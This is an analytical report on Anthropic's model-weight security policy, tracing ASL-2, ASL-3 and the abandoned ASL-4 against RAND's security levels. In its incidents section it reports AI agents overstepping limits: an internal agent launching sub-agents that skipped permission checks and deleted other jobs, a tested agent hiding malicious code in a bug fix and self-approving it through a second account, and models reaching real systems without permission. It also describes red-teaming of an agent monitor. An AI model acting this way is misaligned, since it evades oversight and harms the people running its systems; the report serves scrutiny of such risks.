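Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders know that most of the listed controls have some limitation but cannot tell how serious it is. In February, Anthropic had marked a redaction for only one control, two-party approval. The increase may not mean that the controls got worse, because since July the policy has required Anthropic to show where it has removed material.

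Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also discusses weight security in its chapter on misaligned AI, as one of the measures for blocking harmful actions by models inside the company. In 2025, Anthropic discussed the same controls as a defence against human thieves.

### Incidents that bear on weight security

Anthropic has not disclosed any theft of model weights. The closest incident happened in April 2026, when contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, for about two weeks. They did not obtain any weights.

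Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it learned from an outside tip, according to the French technology site Clubic in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, and by then the contractors had had access to some models for several weeks. In the 2-terabyte example, a thief copying at 100 megabits a second would get about 3% of the file in 90 minutes, but could copy the whole file seven times in two weeks if nobody noticed. Limits on outgoing data therefore depend on fast detection as well as a fast response. The comparison is rough, because the contractors used a supplier's platform and Anthropic monitors access to weights separately.

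A much longer failure affected ASL-3's deployment safeguards. From May 2025, when Anthropic first activated the standard, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off for contractors who rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. A later search of the saved conversations found no clearly worrying misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as more serious than anything else in the August report.

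The gap did not expose any weights, but it is a reason for caution about the security controls. Anthropic had announced that a protection was in place and did not notice for eleven months that it was missing for a large group of people. According to Clubic, the company concluded that other undetected problems of this kind had become more likely.

In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring any of these agents and discovered them only because of the damage. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, though according to ai.rud.is,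 monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or all use of sensitive computers.

AI agents could also try to defeat the approval process. When the British government's AI Security Institute tested models with their usual safeguards off, one agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic's two-party system should be harder to bypass because it requires a physical key, but the example shows why the second party has to be a separate person and not just a separate account.

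Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses that test and three earlier cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. In the earlier cases, an outside company's test environment should have kept the models off the internet but was badly configured. These were failures to contain a model's actions, and no weights left the company. They are still relevant to third-party environments, where Anthropic depends on someone else to set up the network correctly.

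### Has anyone outside checked?

Outsiders have examined some of Anthropic's claims about risk, but the published work is mostly about subjects other than weight security. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report on automated research. One of METR's staff also spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This exercise is much closer than the review to the kind of test weight security needs, because someone tried to defeat a control and Anthropic reported that they had partly succeeded.

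Readers still depend on Anthropic's own account of the security of its model weights. That account is more believable because Anthropic has been willing to publish embarrassing failures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, came to value them and found the August one moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

Anthropic has since delayed a model to improve its safeguards, a decision it announced in November (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The main concern seems to be unauthorised hacking by the model, not theft of its weights.

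## How do ASL-2 and ASL-3 line up with the RAND security levels?

ASL-2 is close to the second of the five security levels for model weights that RAND published in 2024. ASL-3 was close to the third until May 2025, when Anthropic stopped requiring protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process weights, which RAND's third level does require. Anthropic did not make these comparisons itself. Versions 1.0 and 2.2 of the policy contain no claim that an ASL meets a RAND level, and the changelog entries for the versions between them mention none.

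### Five kinds of attack and five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al.) sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources and skill behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which is the protection a system needs against attacks in the category with the same number.

| Category | Most capable operation in the category | Examples | Level |
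|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; hackers who try the same attack on everyone | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person with their own hacking tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major hacking infrastructure, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders, who have far fewer resources | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
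| OC4 | A standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | Many intelligence agencies; leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | One of the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority | The same states at full effort | SL5 |

The budgets are for one operation and exclude tools the attackers already own. Outsiders in OC1 to OC3 start with no access to the target. The top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a later attempt to turn RAND's highest level into detailed requirements, describes OC5 attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

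The step from SL2 to SL3 is much larger than the step from SL1 to SL2. If "several" means four in each case, an OC1 attacker puts in 4 days of work, an OC2 attacker about 20 working days and an OC3 group about 870. The attacker's labour grows fivefold and the budget tenfold from SL1 to SL2, while labour grows more than fortyfold and the budget a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3. A company that is well past SL2 may still be a long way from SL3.

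RAND's categories classify operations, regardless of who runs them. An intelligence agency that spends $5,000 on a fake email to one engineer is running something like an OC2 operation, even if it could mount an OC5 operation.

### From attackers to controls

Each level also has a benchmark, a list of the controls that experts consider roughly the minimum for stopping that level's attackers. To compile the benchmarks, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. With the experts, they rated how feasible each was for each category of attacker on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security.

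Defences against an attack method went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. For example, if bribery scored 1 for OC2 and 3 for OC3, defences against bribery would start at SL3. The experts then adjusted the lists, partly to add overlapping layers of defence in case one failed.

A security level is different from its benchmark, which is a list of controls. A company could reach SL3 with other controls, or install everything on the list badly and fall short. The report describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. According to the report, though, a company can only go so far in substituting one defence for another, because each kind of attack can be a separate route to the weights. More spending on network security, for example, does not make up for an employee who takes bribes.

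A system that meets a security level can still have its weights stolen. SL3 means a system can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers, but the definition gives no figure for "likely". The feasibility scores also refer to a single operation. If a system stopped 90% of such operations and ten groups each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%.

### How the two schemes are connected

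Anthropic based the security appendix of version 1.0 on RAND's then-unpublished report and consulted its authors. In the report's acknowledgments, Nevo and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, for his insights, and Holden Karnofsky for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. Both later defended Anthropic in the dispute over insiders and cloud providers. RAND cautions that not all the experts it consulted support all its conclusions.

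RAND's report cites Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example of the voluntary policies that its levels "align" with, but it doesn't match any ASL to any SL. It also says that such policies had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures. That is a little harsh on Anthropic, which had published two pages of controls drawn from RAND's own draft, though many of them were too general for an engineer to build from.

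From version 2.0 on, Anthropic listed the finished RAND report among the guidance it would follow "where appropriate" for ASL-3. Anthropic did not choose one of the report's security levels, and a company could align with the report by following the benchmark for SL2, SL3 or SL4.

RAND has kept the levels but changed their names. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a new scale for protecting the ideas behind AI models. WSL3 is the same level that RAND called SL3 in 2024.

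### ASL-2 is close to SL2

RAND defines SL2 as a system that can "likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts". Anthropic's October 2024 goal for ASL-2 was a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". The wording is so similar that Anthropic probably took the qualifiers "likely" and "most" from RAND.

Anthropic left out "professional", so it is uncertain whether ASL-2 and SL2 cover the same outside attackers. RAND's OC2 includes a skilled hacker who spends several weeks and $10,000 on one target. SL2 covers this hacker, but ASL-2 may not, because someone that persistent is hardly opportunistic in the ordinary sense. ASL-2 still requires more than SL1, which Nevo and colleagues consider reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

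ASL-2 goes slightly further than SL2 on insiders. RAND leaves them out of SL2, while warning that they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. Anthropic's ASL-2 included an insider programme, which RAND's benchmark lists only at SL3, but Anthropic didn't promise that the programme would stop insiders.

ASL-2 and SL2 match best in their required controls. Many appear in both lists in nearly the same words, including reviews of suppliers, visitor logs, rules on copies of weights, drills for staff, procedures for lost devices and "mandatory external reviews". A few SL2 controls are missing from ASL-2. RAND would add secret text before each user's prompt to make it harder to reconstruct the model from its answers, and would encrypt weights whenever they move between machines. It also expects compliance with the US government's Secure Software Development Framework at SL2, while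 Anthropic mentions that framework only at ASL-3.

Anthropic's standards and RAND's levels call for about the same evidence that security works. Both include outside reviews and rewards for reporting flaws, and Anthropic adds validation such as a SOC 2 audit. Neither requires a test in which someone tries to steal the model weights.

ASL-2 lines up with the RAND levels in much the same way in all three texts. In 2024 Anthropic removed the requirement to monitor for attempts to copy a model through queries, but RAND's benchmark calls for monitoring malicious queries only from SL3. The May 2025 revision did not change ASL-2. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, so this comparison is less open to dispute than the one for ASL-3.

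### ASL-3 compared with SL2, SL3 and SL4

ASL-3 is harder to place because Anthropic changed both the attackers it covers and the way it describes controls.

| Test | 2023 | 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | SL3, plus a weak promise about states | Nearly SL3 | Nearly SL3 |
| Insiders | SL3 in its controls | SL3 | Below SL3 |
| Required controls | Most of SL3 and a little of SL4 | No fixed list; expected measures cover part of SL3 | Same as 2024 |
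| Proof | Part of SL3: a red team that tests for insiders | Part of SL3: plans for audits and outside tests | Same as 2024 |

ASL-3 has always required more protection against outside attackers than SL2, which covers a lone professional hacker but not a cybercrime syndicate. In 2023 Anthropic listed hacker groups, terrorists and industrial espionage as examples of threats it had to stop, and RAND lists almost the same ones for SL3. Anthropic excluded about ten groups with state-level resources. This is consistent with SL3, because those groups probably belong in OC4, a category of attacker that SL3 isn't meant to stop.

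The 2023 promise that states could not steal weights "without significant expense" goes a little beyond SL3 but falls well short of SL4, which should stop most standard state operations. RAND also gives a reason to doubt that expense is a good measure. If a state spends $500,000 on a way to break into a popular web browser and uses it in ten operations, that step costs $50,000 per operation. Whether the theft was expensive depends on whether one counts the full cost of developing the tool or only the cost of using it again.

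Since 2024, ASL-3 and SL3 have differed slightly in which outside attackers they cover. ASL-3 excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, even if the operation is cheap. RAND ranks attacks by capability, so an SL3 system should stop a fake email attack costing $5,000 no matter who is behind it.

The 2023 list of required ASL-3 controls resembles an early summary of RAND's SL3 benchmark. The table below shows where some controls fall in each scheme. The measures listed for 2024 and 2025 are ones Anthropic expected to use, not requirements.

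| Control | RAND level | ASL-3 in 2023 | ASL-3 in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure software development framework | SL2 | "Must" | "Where appropriate" |
| Software inventory | SL3 | "Should" | Expected |
| Access to weights only through controlled software | SL3 | "Should" | No mention |
| Approval by more than one person | SL3 | "Should" | No mention |
| Limit on queries for each set of credentials | SL3 | "Must" | No mention |
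| Decoys for intruders | SL3 | "Should" | Expected |
| Two independent layers of security | SL3 | No mention | No mention |
| Only approved software | SL4 | "Should" | Expected |
| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted while in use | SL4 | No mention | No mention |

The most important gap in the 2023 list is that it doesn't require a second layer of defense. Nevo and colleagues advise companies at SL3 to assume that attackers already have access or abilities nobody expected, so one failure should not expose the weights. A company could have followed all of Anthropic's appendix and still relied on a single barrier somewhere in its security.

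After 2024, the comparison with RAND's levels depends on the case Anthropic makes for its own security. Its framework is loose enough to permit everything in the SL3 benchmark or much less. Anthropic's controls include two-person approval and approved software on staff devices, so its practice has been stricter than its policy in at least those respects.

No version of ASL-3 requires controls close to those of SL4. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts ordinary hardware or software at the most security-critical points, and it calls for four independent layers of security.

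RAND's original scale covers only weights, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's 2023 promise to restrict knowledge of training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for methods. They note that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a thief who learns a few years' worth of methods could train a comparable model with far less computing power. A company might reasonably pursue WSL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Since 2024, ASL-3 has set no standard for methods.

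For SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded team of elite outside specialists who know the system's design and code, and who test what an insider could do. The 2023 policy required a red team with that knowledge to support insider testing but didn't say its members should come from outside. The 2024 policy expects renowned outside testers but doesn't mention giving them access to the code or having them test what an insider could do. Together, the two policies would cover most of RAND's recommendation.

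Since 2024, Anthropic has had to write a formal case. RAND's benchmarks, which are advice to security teams, include no such requirement. At SL4, though, RAND calls for people and automated systems to try to steal the weights. Such a test would be much better evidence than a written case, and a company could run one at any level.

### Does the insider exclusion put ASL-3 below SL3?

As the policy is worded, ASL-3 has fallen short of SL3 on insider risk since May 2025. Nevo and colleagues call reducing insider risk a key goal of SL3. They recommend cutting the number of people with authorised access to the weights and making it hard for those people to copy them. This advice makes sense only for insiders who have access, and Anthropic excluded those insiders from the ASL-3 standard in May 2025.

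The October 2024 exclusion mattered much less. RAND describes OC3 insiders as having far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate. A highly sophisticated employee working for an intelligence service has a state's help and belongs higher on the scale, so a company can exclude that person and still meet SL3.

RAND explains that its SL3 benchmark combines the measures needed against both cybercrime syndicates and insider threats. Its definition of SL3 is looser, describing a system that can likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". A defender of Anthropic could read the "or" as letting a company choose one, but RAND's explanation rules that out.

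A better objection is that RAND could have put syndicates and insiders in separate categories. It grouped them because stopping either takes a similar investment, but it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. With two categories, Anthropic's policy would meet most of the standard for outsiders and fail the one for insiders, which fairly describes ASL-3 since May 2025. Calling it "SL2.5" would be misleading because that implies intermediate protection against everyone, while the policy requires strong protection against outside syndicates and none against a dishonest engineer who already has the necessary access.

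The size of the excluded group matters too. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them is cut drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Anthropic has not said how many people its exclusion covers. An exclusion of 20 people would be fairly narrow and would meet the strictest experts' condition, but an exclusion of 2,000 would mean that ASL-3 does not address one of the main risks SL3 is meant to reduce.

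### A crime group with help from inside

Suppose ten experienced criminals have six months, $1 million and good hacking infrastructure. They find an Anthropic engineer with a permanent login to the systems that process model weights and pay him $400,000 to help.

RAND's definition leaves it unclear which category this operation belongs to. OC3 includes a criminal syndicate without insider access and an insider without much money, but these criminals have both money and an insider's access. If they had no prior connection to the engineer and paid the bribe out of their budget, the operation still seems to fit OC3, since bribery is one of RAND's 38 attack methods. If the engineer was already a member of the gang, the operation is somewhat stronger than anything RAND describes at OC3.

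In either case, the engineer logs in and tries to copy the weights. Under the SL3 benchmark, he can work with them only through software that makes copying difficult, and another person has to approve sensitive requests. The gang then buys a tool to break that software. If this costs $500,000, as in the browser example, the gang has $100,000 left and cannot afford another tool at that price for the second layer of security. It might still get through with a tool it already owns, or by cheaply exploiting a mistake in the system's configuration. But the example shows why RAND wants two independent layers at a level where the attackers have about $1 million.

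The standards treat the case as follows:

- **SL2** does not cover it. The gang has a hundred times the OC2 budget, and insiders are outside the threat model.
- **ASL-3 in 2023** covers it. The gang is a non-state attacker, and Anthropic made no exception for one with inside help.
- **ASL-3 in 2024** covers it too. Organised crime and employees are both in scope, and no state has compromised the engineer.
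- **ASL-3 since May 2025** is unclear, because the gang is in scope and the engineer is not.

If the exclusion takes precedence, ASL-3 offers no more assurance in this case than SL2. The company may still build some protection against the engineer because, as Nevo and colleagues observe, measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders.

### Why assessments of ASL-3 differ

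People often judge ASL-3 by different tests. In their 2024 review, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues described the cybersecurity that version 1.0 required at ASL-3 as "intermediate". Those controls also fall near the middle of RAND's scale.

In Karnofsky's view, security that stops most opportunistic attackers, roughly SL2, would be enough against small terrorist groups. He was judging how much security the threat requires, so someone can agree with him and still think Anthropic should meet the stricter standard it published.

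Habryka argues that a cloud provider's own espionage team could take the weights. Even if Amazon could do this, Anthropic could still meet RAND's SL3. RAND lists industrial espionage under OC3, but an outside team in that category has at most about $1 million and no prior access. A cloud company's team would far exceed that, with its executives' support and free access to the data centre. Anthropic put no limit on the budget or access of the espionage teams in its own list, so ASL-3, read literally, is stricter than SL3 on this point.

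RAND's experts also disagreed about the SL3 benchmark, with some thinking it should be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. The most extreme views were that the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, including states, and that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Someone who holds the first view might consider the 2023 version of ASL-3 close to state-proof, while others use the same evidence to place it at SL3.

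They also argued heatedly about limits on how fast data can leave systems with access to weights, which Anthropic in 2025 considered its most unusual control. Some called such limits incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND's benchmark includes output limits only at SL4, where hardware must enforce them.

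## What was ASL-4 security meant to be, and what became of it?

ASL-4 was meant to be the level at which Anthropic would protect its model weights from states. The company sketched it in 2023 and attached it to two capability thresholds in March 2025, but never wrote the standard. Since February 2026 the policy has set no ASL-4 requirements. It now recommends security against states to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow that recommendation alone. Its main reason is that one company may be unable to reach that level of security without others. The evidence it gives for this is weak, although the time and cost would be serious obstacles.

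### The 2023 sketch

Anthropic described ASL-4 near the end of version 1.0, under the heading "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher". It called the description "an early guess" and warned that its ideas about higher levels were "likely to bear little resemblance to the final version". Abandoning the description therefore broke no commitment, though Anthropic did promise to replace it with something firmer.

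It guessed that an ASL-4 model would meet at least one of these descriptions:

- It has become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- It can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, unless people make a focused effort to stop it.
- Its weights would give a massive boost to a malicious AI programme.

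In its sketch, Anthropic wanted security for such a model to exceed that of the strongest technology companies of the time. Theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if a significant number of employees and the model itself helped the thieves. By contrast, the ASL-3 standard of May 2025 does not cover theft by even one dishonest engineer with access to the right systems.

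Anthropic suggested several measures used to protect government secrets, including SCIFs, the secure rooms in which American officials handle intelligence, and software protection fit for top-secret material. It also listed confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it. Penetration testers would get access to privileged internal accounts, as if they had already compromised senior staff. Automated systems would monitor all use of the model for attempts to copy the weights or tamper with training, and an alarm would trigger a shutdown. Anthropic expected all this to require new security research and "multiple years of advance planning".

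It also called for external audits to help outsiders verify the measures, because a company running an ASL-4 model could do great harm to people who had no say in the matter.

### Closer to SL4 or SL5?

The controls in the sketch look like RAND's SL4, where confidential computing first appears, but the goal is closer to SL5.

Anthropic's term "state-level actors" doesn't distinguish between a state's standard operations, which SL4 addresses, and its top-priority operations, which SL5 addresses. A model that could transform a country's weapons or AI research would probably become a top priority for several states, so a standard that made theft impractical for all of them would have to approach SL5. Preventing theft is even harder if the attackers have help from many employees and the model itself.

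"Prohibitively costly" is open to interpretation, because Anthropic set no figure and what a state is willing to pay depends on what the model is worth to it. A defence that costs $50 million to defeat might deter a state that is merely curious about Claude, but it would not deter one that expected the model to save it years of research.

### Two thresholds and an unwritten standard

In October 2024, Anthropic moved protection against states from the speculative section into the main table of requirements, but only as an expectation. It required at least ASL-3 security for a model that could automate AI research, and expected to need protection against theft by states too, especially if the model dramatically accelerated progress. It planned to set out the requirements once a model reached the checkpoint for programming tasks.

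Version 2.1, in March 2025, tied ASL-4 to two thresholds. A model would reach the first, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources, for example by designing new weapons. In practice, Anthropic would ask whether the model could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected this threshold to require both the ASL-4 Security Standard and the ASL-4 Deployment Standard, and said it would add more about both in a future update.

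The other threshold, AI R&D-5, concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It required at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic thought stronger security might be needed. Anthropic also expected to require an affirmative case, as with AI R&D-4.

Anthropic defined the acceleration as two years of average progress in one. It estimated that three factors had driven progress between 2018 and 2024:

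- growth in computing power, by a factor of 4.2 a year;
- more efficient algorithms, by a factor of 2.8;
- improvements made after the main training run, by a factor of 3.

Multiplying these factors gives an increase of about 35 times a year, or roughly 1,000 times over two years (35 × 35). A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected a thousandfold increase in effective compute within a year. The result depends heavily on the last factor, an informal estimate. If that factor were 2, the annual rate would be about 24 and the threshold only about 550.

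Anthropic was far less precise about the security that would follow. It described the ASL-4 Security Standard only in brackets, saying that the standard "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". It no longer mentioned theft with help from employees or from the model.

The emergency procedures, such as interim measures, also covered nothing above ASL-3. Anthropic had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it, and not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Together, these promises implied that Anthropic would have to stop training or deploying a model if the safeguards weren't ready, but the policy didn't give the details.

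### The promise to define the next level first

In 2023 Anthropic committed to deciding which capabilities belonged to ASL-4, and how to test for their warning signs, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. If a model later came close to ASL-4, training would stop until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.

Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 2.1. It explained in the changelog that the old approach "would add unnecessary complexity", because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

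The explanation is a reasonable argument against grouping different capabilities into one level, since a model might become a superb programmer long before it could help a state design weapons. But it does not explain why the ASL-4 Security Standard, which version 2.1 itself required at AI R&D-5, should remain unwritten.

Critics saw the dropping of the ASL-4 commitment as a retreat. In the title of its May 2025 report on Anthropic's promises about ASL-4, Obsolete accused the company of "quietly backpedalling". The suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 only seven weeks after dropping the commitment. Anthropic did announce the decision in the changelog, but the promise had already become less prominent by October 2024. The executive summary of version 2.0 included only a statement that Anthropic was working on the thresholds for ASL-4, and the changelog entry for that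 version did not mention the promise.

Anthropic arguably kept part of its original promise to "define ASL-4", because it published two higher thresholds before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. But it had not defined the safeguards, which the promise seems to include. The deadline set in 2023 was also the start of training rather than release, and Opus 4 had probably been in training for some time by the end of March.

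If ASL-4 needed years of planning, the security team had to know what to plan for, but Anthropic had not written the standard. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract" and that the urgency of the work on ASL-3 had gone. The goals would have been daunting anyway, but the missing standard made them more abstract. He thought the company could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste resources, or improve its security step by step and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

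### What took the place of ASL-4 in 2026

The 2026 policy lists no controls for any future level. Anthropic explains in an appendix that it found such lists "overly rigid". It prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about its risks, and which attackers the argument should address.

This explains why there is no list, but not why there is no duty. Anthropic had already replaced most of the fixed controls for ASL-3 in 2024 with a required outcome and a set of attackers, and it could have written ASL-4 the same way. The more important change is that version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, the two thresholds closest to the old ones look like this:

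| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan for security | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on the likely attackers |
| Automated research | Ambitious research projects on security; central logs that AI searches for threats | About SL4, plus protection against misuse by insiders with the fullest access, including the chief executive |

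GovAI concluded that Anthropic had weakened its future security commitments while keeping its existing protections. The old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if a rival went ahead without them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI also equates SL4 with the old ASL-4 Security Standard, which is a sensible reading, though Anthropic never defined the standard well enough to confirm it.

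For weapons that already exist, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need precautions against "opportunistic theft", which sounds like ASL-2. For novel weapons it recommends SL4, with nothing resembling SL3 in between.

SL4 may also be too low for automated research. Anthropic thinks a developer should show that stolen weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backed the thief, but SL4 is not meant to stop such a state's highest-priority operations. The SL4 recommendation makes more sense if the strongest states agree to common safety rules, because Anthropic would not require companies under a credible regime to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the United States and China both enforced such rules, for example, the remaining thieves might be weak enough for SL4 to stop. Without an agreement, a developer would probably need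 something closer to SL5.

Anthropic has also changed the thresholds. The one for novel weapons no longer refers to state programmes. A model now crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

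In the 2023 sketch, the AI research threshold depended on how much the weights would help a malicious programme. The current threshold concerns AI progress, and Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a major reason. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test does not count AI that merely keeps progress steady while other sources of growth slow down.

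That test is a sensible way to detect runaway improvement, but a poor way to decide how well to guard the weights. A model could do half of a company's research while a chip shortage held the overall pace constant. It would not meet the test, but a state that stole it would still get an excellent automated researcher.

### Could one company reach this level alone?

In its February 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, but that safeguards for higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". To show the scale of the problem, it quoted RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

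RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach, so the quotation would justify dropping the ASL-4 duty only if ASL-4 had meant SL5. It does not justify dropping a duty at SL4, the level Anthropic now recommends to everyone. The 2023 sketch suggests that ASL-4 meant SL5, but version 2.1 required only protection against "state-level adversaries", which SL4 provides in most cases. Because Anthropic never defined ASL-4, it could later judge the duty by its most demanding interpretation.

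RAND was also writing about help from government, while Anthropic's main concern is competition. An intelligence agency could help one company secure its data centres even if every rival did nothing. Anthropic's need for that help is a good reason to ask for it, but does not show that Anthropic must wait for other AI companies.

The quotation is most relevant to automated research, where Anthropic had said it might need more than ASL-4. It is much less relevant to the CBRN-4 threshold, which concerned states with moderate resources, because presumably few of them could mount the kind of operation that SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic nevertheless dropped the requirement at both thresholds.

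Karnofsky's better argument is that there was too little time. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed attackers that quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic, such as deploying models only in very limited settings.

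Unlike the remark about SL5, this applies to SL4 too. But it shows that the security would be extremely expensive, not that it would be impossible. Anthropic could perhaps keep its most dangerous model in a few isolated facilities and sell only weaker ones. It would lose revenue and probably fall behind. The real disagreement is about whether it should accept those losses when its competitors would not.

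There are good reasons to say no. If a rival has an equally capable model with weaker security, a spy can steal that one instead, and Anthropic's sacrifice achieves little. This argument is weaker when Anthropic is ahead, because its model is then the one worth stealing. Version 3.4 partly accounts for this by committing Anthropic to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

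A requirement that nobody expects to meet can also distort the tests that trigger it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because finding that they had could have forced Anthropic to pause. He does not think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions. But if he is right that it existed, the old rule made it harder to assess models honestly when the assessment mattered most. GovAI accepted much of this reasoning and preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow. It had already thought an actual pause unlikely.

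Critics can reply that Anthropic had other choices. It considered defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance would be easy, and rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. But it could have chosen something between an easy standard and an impossible one, by committing to particular SL4 controls by a certain date, beginning with those that a company can buy or build by itself. GovAI suggested minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals that Anthropic now publishes. Such promises can work. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with producing "a concerted effort" on ASL-3 security, though he is less sure that all of it went to the right things.

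It is also unclear what had changed. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that its required safeguards, which by then included ASL-4, were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Eleven months later it thought it might be impossible for one company to reach the higher levels alone. RAND had published its view of SL5 in May 2024, so Anthropic already had that evidence when it made the more optimistic statement. Karnofsky had long believed security against states was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He had supported the goal anyway, as something to work towards, and had not expected people to treat it as a firm promise by one company.

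RAND's remark is a good reason for Anthropic not to promise SL5 by itself, but it doesn't justify having no binding security target above ASL-3. To justify that, Anthropic has to rely on the argument about competition, which depends on how far ahead it is and how hard it presses governments to act. GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less to win stronger regulation than its own reasoning implied it should.

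### Have any models crossed the higher thresholds?

Anthropic judged in May 2025 that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and found in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed even the AI R&D-4 threshold. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels.

In November 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the current research threshold, but it also stated in its stock-market filing that the company had met it. These statements can both be true because Anthropic counts an expected doubling of progress as well as an observed one.

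It is uncertain whether the old policy would have required ASL-4 security at this point. Its AI R&D-5 threshold also counted projected progress, but it used a fixed yardstick of about thousandfold growth in a year. The current threshold compares progress with a more recent baseline. In Anthropic's illustration, growth would have to rise from a baseline of ninefold a year to 81-fold, far below a thousandfold, so a company could meet the new threshold without meeting the old one.

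Under the current policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security of roughly SL4 at the threshold in the filing. Anthropic itself plans to research stronger security at that threshold.

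## What has the policy committed Anthropic to on security since 2026?

Since 24 February 2026, Anthropic has promised to keep its security at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections and to report on it regularly. It has not promised to reach a higher level on its own. Anything more ambitious is either a goal it may change or a recommendation to the whole industry. Versions after 3.0, up to 3.4, revise some thresholds but leave the security measures unchanged.

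### Plans, goals and recommendations

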